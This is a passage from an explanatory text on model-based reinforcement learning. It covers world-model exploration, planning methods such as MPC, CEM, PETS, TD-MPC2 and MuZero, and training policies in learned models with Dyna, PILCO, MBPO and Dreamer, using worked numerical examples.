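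Optimism about unvisited states also fails with camera images, because almost every state is new. Plan2Explore (2020) instead trained an ensemble of small networks to predict the next latent state and rewarded an exploration policy for reaching states where their predictions differed. Because the policy trained inside the world model, it could learn how to reach an uncertain state before the agent had visited it. Once the agent had collected data there and the networks had trained on it, their predictions converged and the reward disappeared.

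Later methods use the same principle. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement as the exploration reward when it pretrains a world model for driving. Uncertain states are not always useful, so *SENSEI* (2025) adds a second reward for states that a foundation model would rate as interesting. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a single model and measures how much its repeated samples vary. This takes less computation, but it does not distinguish uncertainty caused by missing data from lasting randomness like that of the damp track.

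*Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) also avoids an ensemble but corrects for such randomness. Its agent imagines several action sequences from the same state and compares the spread of their returns with the spread from repeating one sequence. The agent matched or beat the strongest rival on 15 of 18 simulated control tasks.

### Refitting on physical robots

Researchers now use the same loop to train robots with large video models. Guo and colleagues started with a model that had seen mostly successful demonstrations and therefore predicted success too often. They retrained it on a robot arm's own attempts, including failures, at tasks such as stacking blocks and opening a book. The arm's success rate rose by 39.2 points, and training on imagined attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points.

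*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the robot maker AgiBot and two universities, tests refitting most directly. A two-armed robot learned to pull blocks from a stacked tower, toss a ball into a bucket and play a tabletop version of curling. The robot kept running its newest policy while 40 processors searched for better actions inside the world model. Each refit added the robot's latest attempts to the data and made 400 small training updates, then 100 more to keep the model fast. Training took about eight hours with one robot.

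Luo and colleagues repeated the training with the world model frozen after its initial fit to demonstrations:

| Task | Trials | Success, frozen model | Success, refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block extraction | 150 | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Ball tossing | 90 | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Tabletop curling | 135 | 52.6% | 64.4% |

The gain on block extraction is seven extra successes, which could be luck. The other two gains are each about twice their standard error. Over all 375 trials, success rose from 51% to 61%, which is unlikely to be chance.

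They also compared the two models' predictions by replaying the recorded actions of 64 curling episodes in each model and measuring the average colour error per pixel against the real video. The error was 19.5 for the frozen model and 13.0 for the refitted one, which was better on every episode. The gap was widest in the last quarter of each episode, at 23.7 against 14.5. In one episode the frozen model predicted that a stone would slide to the edge of the target, but the real stone stopped at the centre, an error that would change the score. However, the refitted model had trained on these same 64 episodes, so part of its advantage may come from memorising them. The success rates do not have this problem, because they come from new trials on the robot.

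*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that robot systems of this kind refit on a fixed schedule, whether or not the new model is better. It suggests keeping a refitted model only if the policy trained in it does better on later real tasks. That check would take many trials, since 150 were not enough to tell whether refitting helped with block extraction.

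## How does an agent plan with a learned model?

An agent plans by searching over actions in the model before taking one in the environment. It predicts where different actions would lead, compares the predicted returns and takes the action with the highest. If the model is a small table, this search can cover every state. For a robot or a video game, the search has to start from the current state and try a tiny fraction of the possible action sequences, so the planner needs a good way to choose which ones to try.

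### Value iteration on a fitted table

Value iteration finds the best action for every state of a table. It starts with a value of 0 everywhere and repeatedly applies

v(s) ← max over a of Σ P̂(s' | s, a) × [ r̂(s, a, s') + γ v(s') ]

This is the Bellman equation with the fitted probabilities P̂ and rewards r̂ in place of the true ones, and with the best action in place of a fixed policy. For example, the can-collecting robot plans with γ = 0.9 and the table it fitted after ten searches on low charge. That table gives the battery a survival probability of 0.7 and is otherwise correct.

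| Pass | v(high) | v(low) | Best action on low charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | wait |
| 2 | 3.62 | 1.9 | wait |
| 3 | 4.95 | 3.26 | recharge |
| Limit | 16.9 | 15.3 | recharge |

Each pass accounts for one more future step. Recharging earns nothing at first, so it becomes the best choice only on the third pass. The largest error in the values shrinks by at least a tenth per pass, and both values are within 0.1 of their limits after about 50 passes. The resulting policy is correct, even though the true survival probability is 0.6.

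Every pass has to go through every state and action, which is impossible for a machine with 10²⁰ states.

### Model-predictive control

Model-predictive control, or MPC, plans only from the state the agent is in:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Simulate many candidate action sequences in the model, each a fixed number of steps long. This number is the planning horizon.
3. Execute the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted return.
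4. Go back to step 1.

Suppose the cart starts at rest at x = 0 and should be at x = 3 at step 4. The agent uses its fitted rule v' = 0.89v + 0.53a, while the true rule is v' = 0.9v + 0.5a. It compares plans of one, two and three pushes of strength 1, each followed by coasting. A fourth push would come too late to affect the position at step 4.

| Plan | Predicted x at step 4 | True x at step 4 |
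|---|---|---|
| One push | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| Two pushes | 2.42 | 2.31 |
| Three pushes | 2.95 | 2.81 |

Three pushes look best, but an agent that made all three without checking the cart's state in between would miss the target by 0.19. An agent using MPC checks the state after every push. After two pushes, it finds the cart at 0.5 with a velocity of 0.95, where the model had predicted 0.53 and 1.00. From this real state, the model predicts that a third push of strength 1 will reach only 2.83 and that a push of 1.33 will reach 3. The agent chooses the stronger push, and the cart actually reaches 2.97, slightly short of the target because the model still overestimates the effect of the last push. This correction works only if the search includes pushes stronger than 1.

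A longer planning horizon lets the agent consider later consequences, but it also makes the agent rely on predictions that may have drifted far from reality.

### Choosing which sequences to try

The simplest way to search for a plan is to draw action sequences at random and keep the best, as Nagabandi and colleagues did. This works badly for long plans or machines with many joints. If a good plan needs ten actions that each fall in the best tenth of their range, only one random sequence in ten billion qualifies.

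The cross-entropy method, or CEM, uses the results of each round to choose better candidates for the next:

1. Give each action in the plan a Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation.
2. Draw several hundred sequences from these Gaussians.
3. Simulate each sequence in the model and add up its predicted rewards.
4. Keep the best sequences, known as the elites.
5. Set each Gaussian's mean and standard deviation to those of the elites.
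6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then use the final mean as the plan.

Suppose the agent is planning the cart's third push from x = 0.5 and v = 0.95, and in one round it draws pushes of 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.0. The model predicts final positions of 2.40, 2.61, 2.88, 3.14 and 3.36. The two positions closest to the target come from pushes of 1.1 and 1.6, so the new mean is 1.35 and the new standard deviation is 0.25. In the next round, the agent therefore draws pushes close to the best one, 1.33.

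Chua and colleagues compared CEM with random search on the half-cheetah, using the true simulator as the model so that only the search method differed. Both methods simulated 2,500 sequences per decision, which CEM split into five rounds of 500. CEM earned significantly more reward.

CEM can still fail when good plans are rare. If no sequence in the first round comes near the goal, the elites are all poor, and the search may narrow around them. This explains most of the failures that Gao and colleagues saw when they planned with the true simulator. In the cube task, 127 of the 139 failed episodes had no successful candidate at either of the two points they checked. When successful candidates did exist, the planner almost always ranked one of them first.

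The remedy was to start the search in a better place. A second network, trained on demonstrations, retrieves a sequence of actions from a similar situation, and CEM centres its first round on that sequence. The same network also scores how well each candidate fits the start and the goal. A test at the start of each batch of episodes sets the weight of these hints. With the world model unchanged, success rose from 66.2% to 94.7% in the cube task and from 87.7% to 99.2% in Two-Room. It rose by only 0.7 points in a task with a jointed arm, because the test had switched the hints off.

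### Planning with an ensemble

A planner that uses a single prediction for each action ignores how uncertain that prediction is. PETS, a method by Chua and colleagues, accounts for this uncertainty using the disagreement within an ensemble of five networks. For each candidate action sequence, the planner makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each one to one of the networks. At every step, it draws each particle's next state from the Gaussian that its network predicts. The sequence's score is the total reward averaged over the 20 particles.

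A planner that averages the rewards can choose a different action from one that averages the predicted states. The three networks predicted velocities of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9 for a push of strength 4, which the agent had never tried. Suppose a velocity up to 1.7 earns 1, and anything faster hits a barrier and earns −5. The average velocity, 1.5, earns 1. But the three predictions earn 1, 1 and −5, which average −1, so a planner that averages the rewards chooses a gentler push.

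This rule does not penalize uncertainty itself. If a velocity above 1.7 earned 5 instead, the same push would score 2.33, and the planner would choose it despite the uncertainty.

Chua and colleagues either switched each particle to a random network at every step or kept it on one network for the whole rollout. Keeping one network fits the assumption that the true dynamics are fixed and the agent doesn't know which network describes them best. It also separates the effects of randomness from those of missing data, as the variance formula for ensembles does.

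The particles also made long horizons less harmful. Far into the future, they spread out so widely that all candidates score about the same, so those steps have little influence on the choice. On the half-cheetah, a planner without this mechanism did poorly when the horizon was too long.

PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials on all four tasks tested. It had no policy network, so it chose every action by planning.

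### Replacing a long plan with a learned value

An agent can plan a few steps ahead and use a value function to estimate the rewards after that. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low charge and plans a single step with its fitted table. The expected rewards are 0.5 for searching, 1 for waiting and 0 for recharging, so it waits. If it adds 0.9 times the value of the state it would reach, the scores become 14.7, 14.7 and 15.3, so it recharges. Without values, the robot had to look three steps ahead to choose recharging.

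Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, planned only three steps ahead in simulated control tasks. Their agent scores a candidate as

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³Q(z, a)

where Q is the learned value of the action that follows the three planned ones, taken in the predicted latent state z. If γ = 0.99 and every reward is 1, the three rewards contribute about 3 to a return of 100, and Q supplies the other 97. The plan therefore depends heavily on Q being accurate.

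The agent has an encoder, a latent transition function, a reward predictor, five Q-functions and a policy. It has no decoder. Training compares short rollouts with recorded experience, using

loss = 20 × (error in the next latent state)² + 0.1 × reward loss + 0.1 × value loss

In the training loss, each step of the rollout has half the weight of the step before it. The value target is the Q-learning target with the policy's action in place of the maximizing action. The reward and value terms discourage the latent state from collapsing to a constant, because a constant could not predict reward or value. To keep training stable, the agent divides the latent state's 512 numbers into groups of eight and rescales each group into positive numbers that add up to 1. The original TD-MPC did not rescale its latent state this way, and its training sometimes diverged.

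Before each action, the planner runs six rounds, evaluating 512 candidate action sequences in each. Its method is much like the cross-entropy method (CEM), but it gives better elites more weight in the new mean. It takes 24 of the candidates from the policy and starts from its previous plan, shifted by one step.

TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3, the original TD-MPC and the model-free method SAC overall on 104 tasks, using the same settings for every task. The tasks ranged from a simple pendulum to a simulated dog with 38 controls. The gap was clearest in picking up any of 74 household objects, where TD-MPC2 succeeded more than 60% of the time and the other methods failed to learn within the same number of steps.

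Hansen and colleagues also trained models that each learned from recordings of 80 tasks. The average score, out of 100, rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems. TD-MPC2 also does not yet handle discrete actions, such as button presses on a game controller.

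### Refining a plan with gradients

If the model is a neural network, the agent can also use backpropagation to calculate how the predicted return changes with each action, and therefore in which direction to change the action. Training uses the same procedure to calculate how to adjust the network's weights.

For the cart's third push a, the predicted final position is 2.30 + 0.53a. If the score is minus the squared distance from 3, its slope at a = 1 is 0.185. Adding this slope to the push gives 1.185, which moves the predicted position from 2.83 to 2.92. Three such steps bring it to 2.99. A gradient shows whether to increase or decrease the push after one simulation, whereas CEM has to simulate several pushes to find out.

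Gradients have often worked worse than sampling in learned models, partly because they follow the nearest slope and can stop at a poor local peak. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, start from good candidates instead. Their planner takes these steps:

1. Simulate five three-step plans with a trained policy.
2. Mix in a tenth of the actions the planner chose at the previous step.
3. Score each plan with the predicted rewards and a final value, minus a penalty where the Q-functions disagree.
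4. Take one gradient step on each plan's actions.
5. Execute the first action of the best plan.

This takes 5 × 3 = 15 model predictions per decision, compared with 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner. The time per decision falls much less, from 20.8 to 18.2 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, because the card simulates hundreds of candidates in parallel.

The quality of the policy determines how well this works. With TD-MPC2's own policy, refining five plans improved on the policy but fell short of sampling:

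| Benchmark | Policy alone | Five plans with gradients | 512 sampled plans per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (return) | 367 | 433 | 657 |
| HumanoidBench (return) | 224 | 379 | 761 |
| Meta-World (success) | 38% | 62% | 67% |

The result reversed with BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns by imitating the planner. On 24 tasks, the gradient method's average score was 20.5% higher than the BMPC sampling planner's. When Spieler and Behnke started from random plans instead of plans from BMPC's policy, the score for making a simulated humanoid run fell from 531 to 7, even with 512 candidates and five gradient steps.

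These comparisons use three training runs per task. In Meta-World, most runs either always succeeded or always failed, so one run could change a task's score by 33 points. In one button-pressing task, the policy alone scored 100% and the gradient method 67%. The gains on individual tasks are therefore uncertain.

### MuZero

MuZero plans in games without being told the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, all neural networks:

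- The representation function h turns recent observations into a starting hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g predicts the reward and the next hidden state for an action: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f gives a policy and a value for a hidden state: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

Here k counts imagined steps. The hidden state does not have to match the true state or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

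Training starts from a recorded position, applies the next five recorded actions with g, and adds up three errors at every step:

loss = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + a small penalty on large weights

The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target in board games is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next few rewards plus the discounted search value of the state that follows them. The policy target is the share of search visits that each action received. No term in the loss compares the hidden state with anything in the environment.

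The search builds a tree with the current hidden state at the root and an action on each branch. For each branch it stores the number of visits N, the average return Q, and the probability P that f gave to the action. One simulation has three stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, follow the branch with the highest value of Q + 1.25 × P × √(total visits)/(1 + N) until the path leaves the tree. The factor of 1.25 grows very slowly with the number of visits. MuZero also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1.
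2. **Expansion.** Use g to calculate the new hidden state and reward, and f to calculate its policy and value. Add the new state to the tree.
3. **Backup.** For every branch on the path, add up the discounted rewards below it and the new state's discounted value. Include the result in Q and add one to N.

The formula balances actions that have done well against ones the search has hardly tried. Suppose the search has visited Left eight times, with Q = 0.6 and P = 0.7, and Right once, with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.3. Left scores 0.89 and Right scores 0.96, so the next simulation goes right. If that simulation returns 0.3, Q for Right falls to 0.35 and its score to 0.75, and the search goes back to Left, which now scores 0.91. If the search stopped here, the policy target would be 80% Left and 20% Right.

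This search usually gives a better policy than f alone. Training moves f's policy towards the search's, and the improved f then guides later searches.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the legal moves and to detect the end of a game. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, where it has access to the real game. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the prediction function f to give illegal moves low probabilities, since they never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the final result.

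With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, with 50 simulations per search, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, and it beat the previous best agent, the model-free R2D2, in 42 of the games.

Longer searches helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, the agent trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but planning with the learned model still worked as well as planning with the real rules when each search took 10 seconds. In Atari, scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations and then fell slightly, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model. Planning during training still helped in Atari. In *Ms. Pacman*, a version of the agent trained with Q-learning and no search learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

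MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it predicts one hidden state for each action. If the cart may grip or slip on the damp track, that hidden state has to represent both outcomes.

### Value equivalence

MuZero raises the question of what a model has to get right if it doesn't need to predict the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise answer. A Bellman update takes a function v and returns, for each state,

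expected reward + γ × expected v(next state)

under a given policy. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only these policies and functions makes the same decisions with either model.

Suppose the cart has a lamp that turns red or blue with equal probability at each step, and only reaching x = 3 earns a reward. A certain push leads to a state worth 10, whatever the lamp's colour. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the true update is 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 9. A model that always predicts a red lamp also gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. This model predicts the wrong next state half the time, but the error doesn't change the planner's update.

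If the agent now earns the reward only when the lamp is red, the state is worth 10 with a red lamp and 0 with a blue one. The true update is 4.5, but the model still gives 9. If another action is worth 6, the agent should take it but will choose the push instead. Value-equivalent models have this weakness because a model fitted for one reward may drop information that another reward depends on. New reward data alone won't fix this, because the model doesn't represent the lamp's true behaviour. A model that predicts the full state, like those of Chua and colleagues, does not have this problem.

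The more policies and functions a model has to satisfy, the fewer models qualify, and only the true model satisfies all of them. Grimm and colleagues also calculate how quickly the choice narrows. For 100 states and 4 actions, a transition table has 39,600 free numbers. Matching the true updates for four independent policies and ten independent functions still leaves up to 36,000 of them undetermined, so there is a lot of room to choose a simple model.

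This freedom is useful when the model is too small to represent everything. A maximum-likelihood fit spreads the model's limited capacity over all transitions, including the lamp's, so it can miss a model that would be perfect for planning even when the family contains one. In tests on two small grid games and on balancing a pole on a cart, models fitted to match Bellman updates led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, especially at the smallest model capacities. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the same advantage as ignoring aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

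Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero as an approximate case of the value equivalence principle. They suggest that MuZero did better than similar agents because its training covers many policies and many functions. TD-MPC2 lies between the two approaches, because it fits rewards and values but also predicts the encoding of the next observation.

### What planning costs, and when a policy is better

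A trained policy runs a network once per action. A planner runs its model many times:

| Planner | Calculation | Model predictions per decision |
|---|---|---|
| PETS, with a 20-step plan for illustration | 500 candidates × 5 rounds × 20 particles × 20 steps | 1,000,000 |
| CEM in Gao and colleagues' tasks | 300 candidates × 30 rounds × 5 steps | 45,000 |
| TD-MPC2 | 512 candidates × 6 rounds × 3 steps | 9,216 |
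| MuZero in board games | 800 simulations | 800 |
| MuZero in Atari | 50 simulations | 50 |
| Dream-MPC | 5 candidates × 3 steps | 15 |

The counts are not directly comparable, because MuZero's networks are much larger than TD-MPC2's, but they show why planning can be too slow for a robot. Chua and colleagues put the limit for real-time control at about 50 milliseconds per decision. TD-MPC2 meets that limit on a powerful graphics card, which a small robot may not have. MuZero saves time in Atari by searching every fourth frame and repeating the chosen action in between.

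A policy is the better choice when decisions have to be fast and it has already learned most of what planning would find. MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to using its policy alone. On six control tasks with camera images, Spieler and Behnke found that BMPC's policy scored about the same without its sampling planner. The scores were 740 in both cases for a running walker, and 264 against 253 for a hopping robot.

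Planning is worth the extra computation when there is time for it and the policy is weak or the task demands precise lookahead, as Go does. TD-MPC2's policy scored little more than half as much as its planner on the DeepMind Control tasks. Planning can improve even a policy trained to imitate a planner. When a simulated humanoid had to reach a point with its hand, BMPC's policy scored 2,117 alone and 4,348 when Dream-MPC refined its actions.

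## How is a policy trained inside a learned model?

A planner runs its model before every action. An agent can instead use the model only during training, practising on simulated experience to learn a policy that acts without the model. This still takes a great deal of simulation, but the agent does it beforehand, so it doesn't delay the agent's actions.

Methods of this kind differ in where the imagined experience starts, how long it runs and how its results change the policy.

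### Dyna

Sutton introduced Dyna in 1990. In the version called Dyna-Q, the agent follows each real step with n imagined ones:

```
repeat for every real step:
    in state s, take action a; observe reward r and next state s'
    update Q(s, a) using r and s'           (learn from the real step)
    model[s, a] = (r, s')                   (record the step in the model)
    repeat n times:
        pick a state s visited before and an action a tried there
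        (r, s') = model[s, a]
        update Q(s, a) using r and s'       (learn from the imagined step)
```

Both updates use the Q-learning rule, so with n = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. When the agent acts, it looks up the action with the highest Q-value, except when it occasionally picks a random action to explore. Sutton's 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, calls execution "fully reactive" because no planning comes between perception and action.

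*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, tests Dyna-Q in a maze with 47 open squares. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it earns a reward only on reaching the goal. The test varies n, the number of updates the agent makes from simulated experience after each real step. The first episode took about 1,700 steps for every value of n, because the agent knew nothing about the maze. The agent needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance with n = 0, about five with n = 5, and three with n = 50.

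The difference comes from how quickly the reward affects the values of earlier moves. All Q-values start at 0, so in the first episode only the value of the final move into the goal changes. With a step size of 0.1, it rises to 0.1. Without imagined steps, the value of the move before it can rise only when the agent next makes that move, and then only to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095, where 0.95 is the discount factor. With 50 imagined steps per real one, the agent keeps updating earlier moves in the recorded maze while it is still wandering near the start. By the end of the second episode, it has learned good moves almost all the way back to the start.

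These results show the benefit of reusing experience, not of predicting anything new, because every imagined transition is a copy of a real one.

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, also tested what happens when the maze changes, using ten imagined steps per real step. In the first test, a barrier closed the short route after 1,000 steps and a longer route opened. The Dyna-Q agents kept trying the old route, corrected their tables to show that it was blocked, and found the new route after about 800 steps. A third agent learned a separate policy and value function. The original paper reports that it earned almost nothing after the change, but the textbook chapter reports that it recovered too.

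In the second test, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and the old route stayed open. Ordinary Dyna-Q never found the shortcut because its table still showed a wall there, and more planning only strengthened its preference for the old route. Unlike an overly optimistic model, which leads the agent to places where it will discover the mistake, an overly pessimistic model keeps the agent away from them.

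Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. It adds a bonus to the reward for each action, proportional to the square root of the time since the agent last tried that action in the real maze. With a multiplier of 0.01, an action untried for 2,500 steps earns an extra 0.5. The bonus made Dyna-Q+ earn slightly less than it could have while the maze stayed the same.

### PILCO

Dyna-Q stores a value for every state and action, which is impossible for a machine with continuous positions and speeds. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, instead adjusted the parameters of a policy directly, without any value function:

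1. Apply random controls to the machine and record the results.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the records.
3. Predict the states that the current policy would reach at each step of a trial, and add up the expected costs.
4. Calculate how the total cost changes with each policy parameter and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost stops falling.
5. Run the new policy on the machine for one trial, add the records and go back to step 2.

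In step 3, PILCO carries the uncertainty in each prediction into the next. Suppose the model predicts that a push will give the cart a velocity of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The cart then coasts, keeping 0.9 of its velocity at each step, and each new prediction adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.1. The next velocity is 0.45, with a standard deviation of √(0.09² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.13, and the one after that is 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The Gaussian process generally turns a bell curve into another shape, so PILCO replaces that shape with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. This approximation, called moment matching, lets PILCO calculate expected costs with formulas instead of samples.

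The gradient in step 4 comes from the chain rule. If p(xₜ) is the predicted distribution of the state at step t and θ stands for the policy's parameters, then

dp(xₜ)/dθ = ∂p(xₜ)/∂p(xₜ₋₁) × dp(xₜ₋₁)/dθ + ∂p(xₜ)/∂θ

The last term is the direct effect of the parameters on the latest action, and the first term is their effect through the earlier actions, which determined the machine's current state.

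The cost at each step is 1 − exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the target and σ sets how quickly the cost rises with distance. Uncertainty can lower a policy's expected cost. With σ = 1, a state predicted with certainty to be 3 units from the target costs 0.9999. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 2, the expected cost falls to 0.88 because the machine might land near the target. But when the predicted state is at the target, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.67. The agent therefore explores when it is far from the target and becomes cautious when it is close.

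PILCO learned a 305-parameter policy that swung up and balanced a pole on a real cart, using 17.5 seconds of experience over a handful of trials. Deisenroth and Rasmussen compared this with published results from other methods that had learned a cart-pole task from scratch, and each had needed at least ten times as much experience. PILCO needed 60 to 90 seconds of experience for a cart with a two-link pendulum and about 30 seconds for a simulated robotic unicycle with 12 state variables. The learned policy kept the unicycle upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

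Carrying uncertainty forward was essential. When Deisenroth and Rasmussen kept the Gaussian process's average predictions but discarded its error bars, the agent failed to learn the simulated cart-pole swing-up. The first trials never came near the upright position, so the planned movements went outside the data, where the predictions were useless but nothing indicated that they were unreliable.

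PILCO finds only a local optimum. If the cost function is narrow and none of the predicted states come near the target, the gradient is zero and learning stops. PILCO also treats uncertainty about the model as independent noise at every step, which can understate the uncertainty because a wrong model is wrong in the same way each time.

Later researchers have disagreed about moment matching. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) argues that it gives smoother gradients and fewer local optima than simulating sampled states. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021) returns to sampling and reports better data efficiency than other Gaussian-process methods on a simulated cart-pole. Its method also changes the cost function, the model and the optimization, so the gain may not come from the sampling.

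### MBPO

Gaussian processes become too slow for large data sets, so Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, used an ensemble of neural networks. Their method, model-based policy optimization or MBPO, hands the imagined experience to SAC, the model-free learner:

1. Fit the ensemble to all real transitions.
2. Take a real step with the current policy and store it.
3. Pick many past real states at random. From each, simulate k steps with the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction, and store the results in a second buffer.
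4. Make 20 to 40 SAC updates on the second buffer.
5. Go back to step 2, and refit the ensemble at regular intervals.

Dyna is the special case of one-step rollouts (k = 1). Because rollouts start from past states, even short ones can cover the late stages of a long task. Earlier methods simulated whole episodes from the beginning, and their developers often shortened the test tasks to keep the model's errors manageable.

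*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out a second benefit. The buffer of real experience contains actions that older policies chose, while the rollouts contain the current policy's actions, so the learner trains on the consequences of what it would do now. Longer rollouts move further from the old data, but they also chain more predictions together.

Janner and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. The true return of the policy is at least its return in the branched rollouts minus a penalty, which simplifies to

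penalty = 2 r_max × [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

Here r_max is the largest reward, ε_π measures how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error on the states the current policy visits. The first term comes from starting at states that an old policy reached, and it shrinks as k grows. The second comes from the model's errors and grows with every step.

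When γ = 0.9, r_max = 1, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the penalty is 20 without a model, 16.6 at k = 7 and 30.8 at k = 30, and seven steps is the best length. If ε_m falls to 0.01, the best length is 22 steps. If ε_m is above 0.1, the penalty is lowest without the model. The formula is too loose to set k in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1, two returns here can differ by at most 10, and every penalty at ε_m = 0.05 is larger than that. But the formula explains why a moderately accurate model is most useful in short rollouts.

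An earlier version of the formula used only the model's error on the old policy's data and assumed the worst about new states, so it always gave k = 0. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring how its error grew as the policy changed, and found that the error grew more slowly for models trained on more data.

Janner and colleagues' tests agreed with the formula about short rollouts. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and with 500 steps the agent could not learn effectively. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. The researchers also ran SAC without a model but with as many updates per real step as MBPO. It learned only slightly faster than usual,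 so the imagined data mattered, not just the extra updates.

### Dreamer's actor and critic

The Dreamer agents train inside the latent model described earlier. They add an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the value function. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which draws 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps and encodes them into 2,500 latent states. Each state starts an imagined trajectory of 15 steps, in which the actor chooses the actions. One graphics card can simulate all 2,500 trajectories in parallel. The world model stays fixed while the actor and critic are updated, so these updates cannot improve the actor's results by changing the model.

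An imagined trajectory of 15 steps is much shorter than the effective horizon, which is 1,000 steps in DreamerV2 and about 333 in DreamerV3, so the critic has to estimate the rewards after the trajectory ends. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the original Dreamer paper, reports that performance was much less sensitive to the length of imagined trajectories in agents with a critic than in agents without one. Across 20 control tasks with camera images, Dreamer averaged a score of 823 after 5 million steps, while PlaNet, which plans with the same kind of model and has no critic, averaged 332.

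The training target for the critic is the λ-return (lambda-return). The agent calculates it backwards from the end of the trajectory:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

Here vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state, cₜ is the continuation flag, and the last return is the critic's estimate for the final state. (The DreamerV3 paper prints vₜ instead of vₜ₊₁, but the DreamerV2 paper and others use the value of the next state, which follows the reward.) With λ = 0, the return uses one reward and then the critic's estimate, while with λ = 1 it uses all the imagined rewards and the critic's estimate only for the final state. DreamerV2 sets λ to 0.95.

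Suppose we simulate three steps of the can-collecting robot in the learned model, with γ = 0.9. The robot searches with a high charge and its battery runs low, then it recharges, then it searches again and its charge stays high. The critic currently gives the high state a value of 10 and the low state a value of 8.

R₃ = 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11
R₂ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 11) = 9.86
R₁ = 2 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 9.86) = 10.79

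With λ = 0, R₁ would be 9.2, and with λ = 1 it would be 10.91. If the model had predicted that the episode ended after the second step, c₂ and R₂ would both be 0 and R₁ would be 2.36.

Training moves the critic's estimate for the high state from 10 towards the returns of 10.79 and 11, and its estimate for the low state from 8 towards 9.86. Both estimates get closer to their true values under this policy, 16.9 and 15.3, and the next returns will use these better estimates.

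DreamerV3's critic, like its reward predictor, outputs probabilities over a fixed set of values, because the same state can lead to very different outcomes. If 10 and 12 are neighbouring values, a return of 10.8 becomes a target of 60% on 10 and 40% on 12. Hafner and colleagues train the actor only on imagined trajectories, but they also train the critic on recorded ones, at a lower weight, which helps where the model predicts rewards badly.

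The actor's update uses the advantage, Rₜ − vₜ, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. In the example, the advantages are 0.79, 1.86 and 1. DreamerV3's loss for one step is

loss = −[(Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)] × log π(aₜ | sₜ) − 0.0003 × entropy

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the actor gave to its action. Reducing the loss makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Entropy measures how random the actor's choices are, so the last term rewards some exploration.

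S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Dividing by S lets the same entropy weight work whether a game's scores run to 10 or 10,000. The divisor is never less than 1, because when rewards are rare, scaling up tiny differences between returns would mostly amplify the critic's errors.

### Two ways to get the gradient

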